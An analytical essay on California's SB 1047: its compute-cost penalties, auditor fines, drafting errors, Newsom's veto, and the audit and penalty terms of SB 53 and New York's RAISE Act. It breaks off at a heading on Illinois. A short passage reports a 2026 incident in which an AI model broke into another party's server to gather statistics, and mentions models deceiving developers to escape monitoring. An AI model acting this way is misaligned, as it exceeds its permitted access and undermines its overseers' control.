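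The developer's own estimate of training cost would have mattered less in setting a penalty. The definition of a covered model relied on the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", but the penalty clause did not include those words. Both sides could have brought experts on chip prices, and the judge would have decided.

### What compute cost leaves out

Compute cost is harder to manipulate than profit, which depends on many accounting choices, and it rises with the size of the model.

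But it leaves out much of what a company spends on a model, including the salaries of its researchers and the price of its data. It probably also leaves out failed training runs and small experiments, since the clause counted only the computing power "used to train the covered model". The cost of running the model for customers would not have counted either.

The maximum penalty did not depend on revenue. Two companies that had each spent $139 million on training would have faced the same maximum of $13.9 million for the same violation. For a company with sales of $10 billion a year, that is about twelve hours of revenue. For a start-up that had raised $200 million and had no sales, it would be more than a fifth of the money left after training.

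Compute cost also does not reflect the damage a violation causes. If a first violation involving the $139 million model caused $500 million of damage, the maximum penalty would be less than 3 percent of the damage. If it caused $500,000 of damage, the maximum would be almost 28 times the damage. A judge could have imposed a smaller penalty in the second case but could not have exceeded the maximum in the first. Later laws in California and New York set fixed dollar limits instead.

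### Repeat violations and fine-tuned models

The 10 percent figure would have applied to a developer's first violation and the 30 percent figure to later ones, but the Legislature did not define "subsequent violation". At least three questions would have reached the courts.

One open question is whether an earlier violation had to involve the same model. Suppose a developer caused harm by breaking the law with one model in 2026, and again in 2027 with a new model that cost $500 million to train. The maximum penalty for the 2027 violation would have been $150 million if violations were counted by company, but $50 million if they were counted separately for each model. The Attorney General, arguing for the higher figure, would have had the better case, since the purpose of a higher penalty is to deter a company that has already been caught once.

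It is also unclear whether a harmless violation counted as a first violation. For example, a developer might have skipped its audit in 2026, with no percentage penalty, and then released a model that injured people in 2027. The clause applied the same harm condition to both percentages, so "first violation" most naturally means the first violation that met that condition. On that reading, the skipped audit would not have raised the later penalty.

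It is also unclear whether two breaches in a single event could count as a first and a later violation. If a developer both ignored its own protocol and released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the Attorney General might have asked for 10 percent for one breach and 30 percent for the other, a total of $55.6 million for the $139 million model. The developer would have replied that two breaches in the same event do not make a company a repeat offender.

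The answer matters more because the percentages applied to each violation. The Legislature capped the total for related violations at $10 million for auditors and companies that rent out computing power, but it set no cap on the total percentage penalty. If a court had found ten separate harmful violations, the maximum would have been 10 percent plus nine times 30 percent, or 280 percent of compute cost, which is about $389 million in the $139 million case. A judge would probably have treated closely connected breaches as one, and constitutional limits on excessive fines might also have applied, but a developer could still have owed more than 30 percent in total.

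Fine-tuning raises a different problem, because the maximum penalty depended on whether the cost of the original training counted. If a company created a new covered model by spending $20 million to fine-tune someone else's model, which had cost $139 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $2 million counting only the fine-tuning, or $15.9 million counting the original training too.

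The bill's text slightly supports the lower figure. Its definition of a developer treated heavy fine-tuning as "initial training", which suggests that only the fine-tuning counted as training the new model and that the earlier work belonged to a different model. The lower figure is also fairer to a company that did not pay for the original training. The Attorney General could have replied that the new model's abilities came mostly from the first $139 million of training, and that a $2 million penalty was far too small for a model that powerful.

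The argument for the higher figure is stronger when the same company did the original training and the fine-tuning. thezvi assumed that a developer's own fine-tuning costs counted toward the $100 million threshold. If fine-tuning is part of the cost of training a company's model, it is hard to see why a court would let the company exclude the original training from the penalty calculation.

If a third party did only light fine-tuning, spending $1 million for example, and the original developer was responsible for the resulting harm, the penalty would have depended on the cost of training the original covered model.

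### Fines for auditors and two drafting faults

Auditors and companies that rent out computing power would have faced a separate set of fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation, up to $100,000 for any later one, and up to $10 million in total for related violations. None of these fines depended on harm. An auditor could have been fined for breaking its duties under the audit clause, or the state's audit rules, only if it did so intentionally or with reckless disregard.

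The clause waived the need to prove intent or recklessness for one duty, which it identified as paragraph (6) of the audit clause. But paragraph (6) required the developer to publish the audit report and give the Attorney General access to it, so an auditor could not have violated that paragraph. The ban on knowing, material misrepresentations by auditors was in paragraph (7).

Legislators clearly meant paragraph (7). The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes these fines as penalties for auditors who knowingly make material misrepresentations. The wrong number is probably left over from an earlier arrangement of the paragraphs.

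The mistake would have made little difference in practice. An auditor who knowingly lied in a report would still have violated the audit clause intentionally or at least recklessly, so the Attorney General could have sought the same fine under the more general wording. The mistake also did not create a fine for developers that hid their reports, because this part of the clause applied only to auditors.

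The other fault was more serious. The Legislature set the $50,000 limit for "a first violation of Section 22604", the section on companies that rent out computing power. It named no amount for an auditor's first violation. A court could have read the clause in at least three ways:

- The $50,000 limit applied to auditors too, and legislators forgot to mention them.
- An auditor paid nothing for a first violation and up to $100,000 for the next.
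- The only limit on a first fine was the $10 million total.

The first reading is the most sensible, because it would be strange to list auditors among those who must pay and then let each of them lie once without penalty. But an auditor's lawyers would certainly have argued for the second, and courts have been reluctant to impose a penalty that a statute does not clearly set. The ambiguity mattered because an auditor might complete only a few of these audits, so its first violation could easily have been its only one.

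Section 22603's incorrect cross-reference to the state's audit rules is less of a problem for penalties. The penalty clause referred to regulations under the entire relevant section, so the Attorney General could still have sought a fine from an auditor that deliberately broke the audit rules.

These fines would have been small even without the drafting faults. thezvi worried that an auditor "could sign up to pay" them, given that the models cost more than $100 million to train. A first fine would have been at most a tenth of the fee for a $500,000 audit. An auditor would have needed about a hundred related violations to reach the $10 million total.

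The Attorney General might have been able to seek a larger penalty from an auditor whose dishonesty led to harm. The percentage penalty applied to "a violation" that caused harm, and the clause was not explicitly limited to violations by developers. If an auditor falsely certified that a model that cost $139 million to train was well protected, and thieves stole it as a result, the state could have sought up to $13.9 million from the auditor. A court might have refused because the Legislature had written separate fines for auditors. For most auditors, losing clients and being sued by the victims would have been more realistic threats.

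### Damages and affiliated companies

After a disaster, damages could have been much larger than the percentage penalty, because they compensate for a loss and so rise with the harm, not with compute cost. If a violation involving the $139 million model had caused $500 million of harm, a court could in principle have awarded $500 million in damages and added a penalty of up to $13.9 million.

The bill did not say whose losses the Attorney General could claim. The state's own costs, such as emergency services, are the clearest case. The Attorney General could less clearly have collected money for every injured person or damaged business. Victims could still have sued for themselves under other laws. The bill assigned the penalties to a state fund, the Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund, rather than to victims.

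The Attorney General could also have sought punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant. California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice for such an award, and an audit report might have supplied some of it. If an auditor had warned executives that a model would help people attack hospitals, and emails showed that the executives released it anyway to meet a sales target, a jury might have found more than ordinary carelessness.

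A large award is worth little if the defendant has no money, and the Legislature anticipated one way of arranging that. Suppose a wealthy company trained its model through a subsidiary that owned nothing but the model, so that victims could never collect from the parent. A court had to ignore the legal separation and make both companies responsible for the full amount, as far as other law allowed, if it found that:

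- the companies had designed their structure to limit or avoid liability, on purpose and unreasonably;
- as a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or the enforcement of a court order.

Pillsbury reported this rule without its conditions, which makes it sound much harsher than it was. The rule probably would not have affected a corporate group that had set up a subsidiary years earlier for tax reasons. It also did nothing about a developer that was too small to pay for a catastrophe and had no rich parent company.

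The final bill kept the July ban on shifting liability to customers by contract. The ban did not appear to prevent developers from buying insurance, because an insurer takes on risk in return for a premium, not for access to the developer's products.

### Audit results and reasonable care

The results of the yearly audit were not among the four factors that the bill listed for judging reasonable care.

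This probably mattered less than it seems. The Legislature did not limit courts to the four factors, and an audit report would have been direct evidence about at least two of them. For example, if an auditor had found that staff skipped half the tests in a protocol, that would have shown that the developer had not followed it faithfully.

A favorable audit report would have helped a developer in court without protecting it completely. If a company's procedures passed an audit in October and its model caused a disaster in December, the company would have shown the report to the judge. The Attorney General could then have asked whether the auditor had tested the model or only read the company's records. This was sensible, because guaranteed immunity would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

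The bill required developers to hire an auditor, and taking reasonable care to find one was no defense for skipping the audit. A company that had approached every qualified firm and found them all too busy would still have been in violation, although a judge could have given it extra time.

### Criticism of the penalties and court orders

Some supporters thought the August amendments had made enforcement too weak. thezvi called it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines until after large harms, which might be catastrophic. He exaggerated slightly, since small harms and imminent risks could also lead to the penalty. But his main point is sound, because a fine cannot undo a mass killing.

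He still supported the bill because he expected it to work mostly in other ways. Outsiders could read a developer's protocol and object to it, the Attorney General could go to court if the danger was serious enough, and victims could later use the protocol as evidence in ordinary lawsuits. His expectation is reasonable for a company that cares about its reputation and has enough money to pay damages. It is less reasonable for a company that doesn't care about its reputation and couldn't pay, and the bill's penalties had to work on that kind of company too.

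In its August letter, Anthropic instead criticized the bill for still letting the Attorney General enforce all of it through court orders, even before any harm occurred. The company considered this power much narrower than the earlier enforcement powers but "still a vector for overreach".

The letter gave no example, but suppose the Attorney General decided that a developer's tests for biological weapons were too weak and asked a judge to order stricter ones, while the developer believed its own tests were better. Even though nobody had been hurt and experts disagreed, the company might have had to delay its release while the case continued. The state could recover its legal fees if it won, but section 22606 had no such provision for developers. Some companies would have changed their tests just to avoid the lawsuit.

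Anthropic also urged the state not to use the bill for unrelated goals. SB 1047 would not have let an Attorney General sue a company over its effect on jobs or elections, but one who disliked that effect might have looked for a flaw in the company's safety protocol and sued over that instead. Anthropic thought the burdens were likely to be manageable if the executive branch acted judiciously. Whether it did would have depended on who held office, which the bill could not control.

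The irreparable injury test was the supporters' main protection against such lawsuits, and a judge would also have had to find a violation of the bill. Both requirements limited the Attorney General, but the supporters could not rely on a strict test for court orders and also expect those orders to secure every missing audit. A judge who demanded proof of serious danger would have stopped most overreach but left the audit duty almost without a remedy. A looser test would have made the duty easy to enforce, but might also have allowed the disputes about testing that worried Anthropic.

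A modest fine for procedural violations would have avoided much of this conflict. The Legislature used such fines elsewhere in the same section. A company that rented out computing power could have owed $50,000 for failing to record a large customer's identity, even if no harm resulted, but the section set no fixed fine for a developer that refused all year to hire an auditor.

Anthropic might well have accepted a fine of this kind for some violations. In its July letter, it agreed that the state could act before any harm occurred if a developer failed to publish or implement a protocol, or lied about it. In its August letter, it argued that transparency alone would leave companies with only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval", and that they also needed harder incentives. It suggested stronger liability, insurance rules, or private regulators with a reason to prevent catastrophes.

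If an audit cost $500,000, a developer might have chosen to pay a single $50,000 fine instead. A fine of $10,000 for each day without an auditor would have exceeded the cost of the audit after 50 days. A judge could have imposed the daily fine by deciding only whether the company had hired an auditor, without deciding whether the model was dangerous or the developer's tests were good enough.

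## The Governor's veto in September 2024

Newsom explained his veto in a short message to the State Senate. He objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models it covered. He did not mention audits, audit reports, how long developers had to keep those reports, or the size of the penalties. Most opponents who had lobbied him had also said little about these clauses.

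### What opponents told the Governor

Eight House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August, urging him to veto the bill if it passed. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move. The part of their letter most relevant to the audit clause was its objection to certification. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they argued that it was "difficult if impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including privacy. A developer could hardly promise that nobody would misuse its model without monitoring how everyone used it.

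The members were writing about the July text. The amendments that Wiener announced the same day removed the developer's sworn certification, and the auditor's remaining certification covered what the developer had done, not what its users might do later. The objection was therefore much weaker by the time the bill reached Newsom. It still applied to the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because complying with it required a forecast.

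Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo sent Newsom a copy of their letter to the Speaker of the Assembly. Supporters often defended the bill by pointing out that only a few large companies would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that those companies could gain influence over the regulators and use it to protect their position. They wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to meet the same requirements. The bill barred members of the Board of Frontier Models from holding a financial interest in any company the board regulated, but it could not stop a few companies from dominating the consultations on audit rules.

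OpenAI and the national business lobby cared more about who would enforce the rules. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, copied to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should manage the risk of biological and nuclear weapons, and objected to giving the work to California's Attorney General and a state board. It feared that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. This could have been a problem for the audits, since the Government Operations Agency would have needed such experts to write its rules. The letter did not discuss audits or the size of the penalties.

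PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. He was nearly right, because OpenAI had criticized the choice of enforcers but not what developers would have to do. The company also supported the goal of developing and releasing frontier models safely.

*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), sent on 22 August, called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. It did not discuss audits, penalties or thresholds. The federal guidance on managing the risks of powerful models was voluntary, so companies could legally ignore it.

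Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the House members in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi suggested that if they thought the subject belonged to Congress, they should pass a federal law, which could override California's. The final bill did not apply where federal law preempted it. Gandhi also corrected the claim that developers would have to follow testing guidance from NIST that did not yet exist. NIST had published draft guidance in July, and the bill only required developers to consider it.

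The California Chamber of Commerce raised the objection closest to Newsom's own in its 23 August floor alert to Assembly members. The Chamber complained that the bill would "fixate on computing power and cost rather than capability". It thought this made the bill both too broad and too narrow, since cheaper and more efficient models could cause critical harm without being subject to any of the bill's checks. Newsom made a very similar argument five weeks later, though he may not have taken it from the Chamber.

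### Cost and computing power as measures of danger

Newsom (2024) wrote that a key question was whether to regulate a model according to its cost and the number of computations, or to evaluate its actual risks regardless of these factors. He thought it was a mistake for the bill to focus only on the largest and most expensive models.

This is a fair description of the threshold. The bill would not have covered a cheap model that was very good at designing viruses, but it would have required a protocol and a yearly audit for a model that cost $200 million, even if every test suggested that model was harmless.

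But a threshold based on danger would be hard to apply, because many of the bill's duties began before training, when there was no model to test. A developer could estimate the compute cost in advance, as the bill required. The spring drafts would have exempted models that their developers judged to be safe, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to make that judgment too early.

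The bill also used cost and computation to decide which developers had to evaluate risk. Once it covered a model, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and protect it with cybersecurity suited to its risks. Newsom's message nonetheless reads as though the state had to choose between counting computations and evaluating risk.

The agency's yearly updates of the two operation counts would have addressed part of the Governor's objection, because the new counts had to reflect scientific literature and apply to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million and $10 million amounts.

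The bill's $100 million minimum limited how many models the agency could add by lowering the operation threshold. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $139 million. The agency could have halved the threshold to 5 x 10^25 operations, but the bill still would not have covered a model trained with that many, because it would have cost only about $70 million. Lowering the threshold below about 7.2 x 10^25 operations, which would have cost $100 million, would have added no further models. If prices fell until 10^26 operations cost $97 million, lowering the threshold by any amount would have added no models.

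The agency had much more freedom to narrow the bill. It could have raised the threshold to 10^27 operations and exempted models that cost several hundred million dollars, provided it could show that they did not pose a significant risk.

The fixed amounts were partly a promise to small developers. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* stressed that no government agency could change the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, so smaller projects would never create obligations under the bill. Letting an agency lower the dollar amounts would have met Newsom's objection but given start-ups reason to worry that the law would later cover them.

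### Smaller models and a false sense of security

Newsom next argued that the bill could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so.

If people read every year that an auditor had approved the largest models, some might assume that someone was checking the others too. A published audit report would not have assessed smaller models from companies the bill did not cover.

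The whistleblower section did apply to some smaller models. It would have protected an employee who told the Attorney General that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was not a covered model and the employer had broken no law. But the employee had to work for a developer of a covered model or for one of that developer's contractors. An employee of a small company that made only a virus-design model would not have been protected.

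The risk of a false sense of security is a good reason to explain a law's limits or extend it to dangerous small models, but a weaker reason to have no law, because larger models can be dangerous too. Newsom did not propose a lower threshold. He raised the false sense of security in the same sentence as a worry about curtailing innovation, and a lower threshold would probably have curtailed it more.

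In a statement released by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, Wiener said the Governor's criticisms were that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both complaints can be true, since a law can miss a dangerous small model and burden a harmless large one. But they require different changes, and Newsom did not explain which he wanted.

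Newsom gave no example of a small model that was as dangerous as a large one. His veto message was too short to include much evidence, but he criticized the bill for lacking an empirical basis, and his own claim about smaller models was a prediction.

### Where and how a model is used

Newsom also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", as long as a large system performed them.

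The duty to hire an auditor did not depend on what customers did with a model. A company whose covered model only summarized emails would have needed a yearly audit, while a hospital that used a small model to choose treatments would not. But the bill set no separate standards for basic functions. For example, it would not have required a special audit of a spelling checker that the company added to its covered model.

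Regulating by use works best when the danger comes from the use. If a bank's model unfairly refuses loans, the state can regulate lending decisions and leave the model's other uses alone. This approach is less suited to the critical harms in SB 1047, because a model that summarizes emails might also help someone plan a cyberattack, and anyone who steals its weights can ignore the developer's intended uses.

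In a coalition's lobbying letter to Newsom, NetChoice (2024) had also argued that the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. After the veto, thezvi took the opposite view in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*. He thought it made little sense to let companies develop systems unsafely and then restrict what the companies could tell people to do with those systems, since there would be no way to enforce such limits on the users.

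His objection is convincing for models whose weights anyone can download, but less so for models that customers can reach only through the developer's service, because the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. The state could have regulated both the development and the use of these models, and Newsom had already signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. He did not explain why those laws made a separate rule for catastrophes unnecessary, and elsewhere in the message he agreed that the state needed one.

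### The need for evidence and flexibility

Newsom wanted any framework to keep pace with the technology. He did not agree that the state had to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define "empirical trajectory analysis", but it presumably means a study of how quickly models are gaining abilities and which of them are dangerous.

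The bill was more adaptable than this criticism suggests. It would have required the agency to revise its audit rules and safety guidance every year, in addition to updating the operation counts. Developers would have had to review their protocols every year to reflect new capabilities and industry practice. Only the Legislature could have changed the basic duties, but those were general enough to still apply after a good deal of technical change. For example, a developer could have replaced all its tests for biological weapons without an amendment to the law.

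Newsom praised the U.S. AI Safety Institute for developing evidence-based guidance on national security risks. SB 1047 already tied the state's audit rules and safety guidance to that institute's work, so if the institute had found a particular test useless, California could have changed its rules in response without a new bill.

Newsom's demand for evidence is more persuasive as a criticism of the starting figures. The bill does not explain why the threshold should be $100 million rather than $50 million or $200 million. The agency would have had to consider how much computing power had gone into covered models identified as likely to cause critical harm, but it would have learned little from this about the smaller models that worried him.

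Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because some of the world's leading AI experts had helped write it. Their involvement is a reason to take the bill seriously, but it does not show that a particular threshold is right. Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that a framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data and be fit for purpose, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

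Neither Newsom nor Lofgren discussed the evidence that the bill would have produced. Developers would have had to send the Attorney General incident reports and yearly assessments of what their models could do, and auditors would have recorded how well the safety protocols worked in practice. California could have used this information to learn how dangerous the models were. A narrower law with only the reporting duties would also have collected much of it, and might have suited a governor who thought the science was not developed enough for stricter rules.

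Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters on two other points. Like Wiener, he said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, a position that conflicted with Anthropic's July proposal to rely mostly on liability after harm occurs. He also thought a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. He thus rejected OpenAI's main argument, although OpenAI had wanted the veto.

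### What Newsom did not say about audits and penalties

The veto message described the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" and creating a board to oversee the development of large models. Newsom did not name any of the individual duties in section 22603, so his complaint about "stringent standards" could have covered the audit, the shutdown requirement or the ban on risky releases.

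The Governor came closest to discussing penalties when he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He was describing what he wanted from a law, and did not claim that SB 1047 failed to provide it. He also did not say whether "bad actors" meant careless developers, people who misuse models, or both.

The bill would have met Newsom's standard only in part. A maximum fine of 30 percent of compute cost was severe for a developer whose repeated violations hurt people. But the rules on repeat violations and on auditors' first fines were unclear, and a developer that only skipped its audit would normally have faced no fine. Newsom could have used any of these faults to justify the veto, but nothing in his message suggests he had noticed them.

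A hurried reader of press and legal summaries could easily assume that Newsom objected to audits. The Decoder, an AI news site, mentioned that the bill would have made safety protocols subject to external audits, then immediately reported Newsom's reasons for rejecting it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, listed the yearly audit among the bill's requirements in its account of the veto. Both describe the bill accurately, and neither says that Newsom objected to audits.

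Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, gave an explanation that Newsom had not. She attributed the bill's failure to the power of a wealthy technology industry that wanted to avoid regulation. Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times earlier that month that this was one of the rare bills on which the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". The remark suggests that lobbying could have swayed him, but it does not show who lobbied him or whether anyone had complained to him about the audits.

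### How the threshold objection affects the penalties

Although Newsom did not discuss the size of the penalties, his argument about thresholds also applies to them, because the bill tied both to the cost of computing power. If the cost of training is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, it is also a poor measure of how heavily to punish a developer whose model hurts someone. A developer that spent $500 million on computing power would have faced a maximum penalty five times as high as one that spent $100 million, even if the cheaper model had done far more damage. A model that cost too little to meet the threshold would have carried no penalty under the bill, however much harm it did.

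In one respect, the objection is stronger against the penalty than against the threshold. Legislators needed a threshold that developers could apply before training, when a model's dangers were unknown. By the time a judge set a penalty, the harm would usually have happened, so the law could have tied the amount to the damage. Basing the penalty on compute cost was easier to defend for a violation that had created only an imminent risk, since there would have been no damage to measure.

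Supporters of the penalty could have answered that it was never meant to measure danger. A fine has to be large enough for the company to notice, and a company that can spend $500 million on a training run can probably afford a larger fine than one that spends $100 million. A judge could also have ordered a small payment for a small injury. Newsom's argument therefore shows only that compute cost was a rough basis for the penalty, not that the clause was unworkable.

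Newsom preferred to regulate models by risk, based on what they could do or where people used them. A law written that way would also have covered some models that cost very little to train. If the compute for a model cost $200,000, a fine of 10 percent would be $20,000, which might not deter anyone. The legislature would have needed another way to calculate the fines.

### After the veto

Wiener complained that the Governor's office had not offered its criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. Legislators had amended it ten times, and some of Newsom's objections would have been fairly easy to address. For example, legislators could have let the agency extend the law to cheaper models that tests had shown to be dangerous. Small developers would have been less certain whether the law would cover them, but legislators could have debated that trade-off.

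He also warned that the companies building the most powerful models now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats from AI might develop quickly.

The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which the Los Angeles Times described as a major hurdle. The bill had received 30 votes in the Senate, three more than an override required, and 48 in the Assembly, six short of the 54 required there.

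Opponents differed in what they wanted next. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) wanted clear and consistent definitions, conformity with national standards, and stronger enforcement against uses of AI that were already illegal. Lofgren still preferred federal legislation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the members of Congress who had sought the veto, urging them to pass national versions of the provisions they had said they liked, including whistleblower protection (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

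On the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) named three people who would help lead the state's work on guardrails for generative AI: Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom also ordered state agencies to expand their assessments of risks from potentially catastrophic events.

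The three leaders first described their assignment publicly on 11 December, in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024). The group's role was to advise the state, so it could recommend audits but not order a company to have one. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the group's final report on 17 June 2025, while the Legislature was working on a new bill.

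## Audits and penalties in the laws of 2025 and 2026

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI models since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. None of them bases its penalties on compute cost, and only Illinois requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

### What California's expert group recommended

The group that Newsom appointed after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report named third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key ways to make AI companies more transparent.

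In such evaluations, the evaluator tests the model itself, while an auditor under SB 1047 would mainly have checked whether the developer had followed the law and its own procedures.

A letter from Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored California's next bill on frontier models, described the group's approach as "trust but verify". The letter appears in the staff analysis for the Assembly vote, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), and quotes the group's view that transparency is vital for pre-release tests, "spanning both developer-conducted and externally conducted evaluations". The group also warned that people might treat such tests as assurances of safety, perhaps wrongly.

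This passage calls for companies to disclose outside tests, a weaker demand than requiring them to commission any. Secure AI Project selected four recommendations for the bill to implement: transparency about how companies manage risk and test their models, incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. They did not include a mandatory audit.

### SB 53 and the missing audit

Wiener wrote a new bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

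Most of SB 53's duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law dropped SB 1047's test based on the cost of computing power. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for relying on cost and the number of operations, but the law he signed kept the same operation count. According to the law's findings, models from smaller companies may also pose catastrophic risks in the future, and the state may then need another law.

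A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is much like the safety protocol in SB 1047. The framework must explain how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident involving its model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The law lists topics for the framework to cover but does not set a standard for how the company addresses them.

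One of those topics is the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can lawfully report that none were. But if its framework promises outside tests and it skips them, it breaks the law. Because these voluntary promises are enforceable, a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

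A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. By 2 September, the bill no longer included this requirement. The staff analysis of that version gives no reason for the change, although it describes the bill as narrower than SB 1047 and as a "light-touch approach" built on transparency. Legislators probably dropped the audit requirement to make the bill easier to pass and sign. The requirement would have suited a transparency law quite well, because readers can use a published audit report to check whether a company's account of itself is true. The final bill's findings still describe whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency, but they omit outside evaluations, the third item on the expert group's list.

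Without an auditor, the state depends on employees, incident reports and whatever the company publishes. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the original for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the unredacted protocol at any time. SB 53 does not, so the Attorney General would have to rely on ordinary investigative powers.

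### Incident reports and penalties under SB 53

Developers send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. Under the bill's 2 September version, the reports would have gone to the Attorney General. The Attorney General's department estimated that its work under the bill would cost about $2 million a year and said it could not cover this from its existing budget, which may help explain the change. The Attorney General still enforces the law but does not receive the reports automatically.

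The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, the deadline Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines an incident much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to report the theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, such a theft counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer might not have to tell the state until someone had been hurt.

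The June 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably would not count either, even if the model was large enough, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In this breach, the model broke into someone else's server to look for statistics, which is a different kind of misconduct from deceiving its developer.

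The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. A large developer can incur it in any of these ways:

- it fails to publish or send a required document;
- it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework;
- it fails to report an incident;
- it does not follow its own framework.

SB 53 allows penalties for a breach even if it harms no one. SB 1047 would normally have allowed only a court order and legal fees then, so SB 53 is stricter in such cases, but it is far more lenient when a breach injures people.

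The Legislature did not define what counts as one violation. If a framework requires twelve tests and the developer skips them all, the Attorney General could argue for twelve violations and the developer for one. The maximum penalty would differ by $11 million, and the law sets no limit on total penalties.

The penalty clause also covers only large developers. A company with revenue of $400 million that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report about it and report incidents, but it does not face this penalty if it fails to do so.

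### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version still covered companies based on how much they spent on computing power. It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

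Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists fixed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 1047 would have set its maximums at 10 and 30 percent of the cost of a model's compute, which gives the same amounts when that cost is $100 million. If the cost were $1 billion, the New York limits would be the same, but SB 1047's would have been ten times as high.

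Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would soon rewrite it through what New Yorkers call "chapter amendments". For a short time, the signed text differed considerably from the expected law. Mondaq reported the text's penalty limits of $10 million and $30 million, then added that the Governor's press release gave $1 million and $3 million.

The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the whole article that Hochul had signed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that much of the new wording came from California's law, but that several of New York's own provisions survived.

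Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two changes that matter most here. Legislators replaced the compute test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to the $1 million and $3 million that Hochul had announced. A repeat offender can still owe three times as much per violation in New York as in California.

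New York's final RAISE Act does not require a yearly outside audit. It creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, which would total $365,000 over a full year.

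The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only New York's Attorney General can enforce it. A developer can owe a penalty for failing to report an incident or for giving false information, even if no harm has occurred.

### How Illinois came to require an audit

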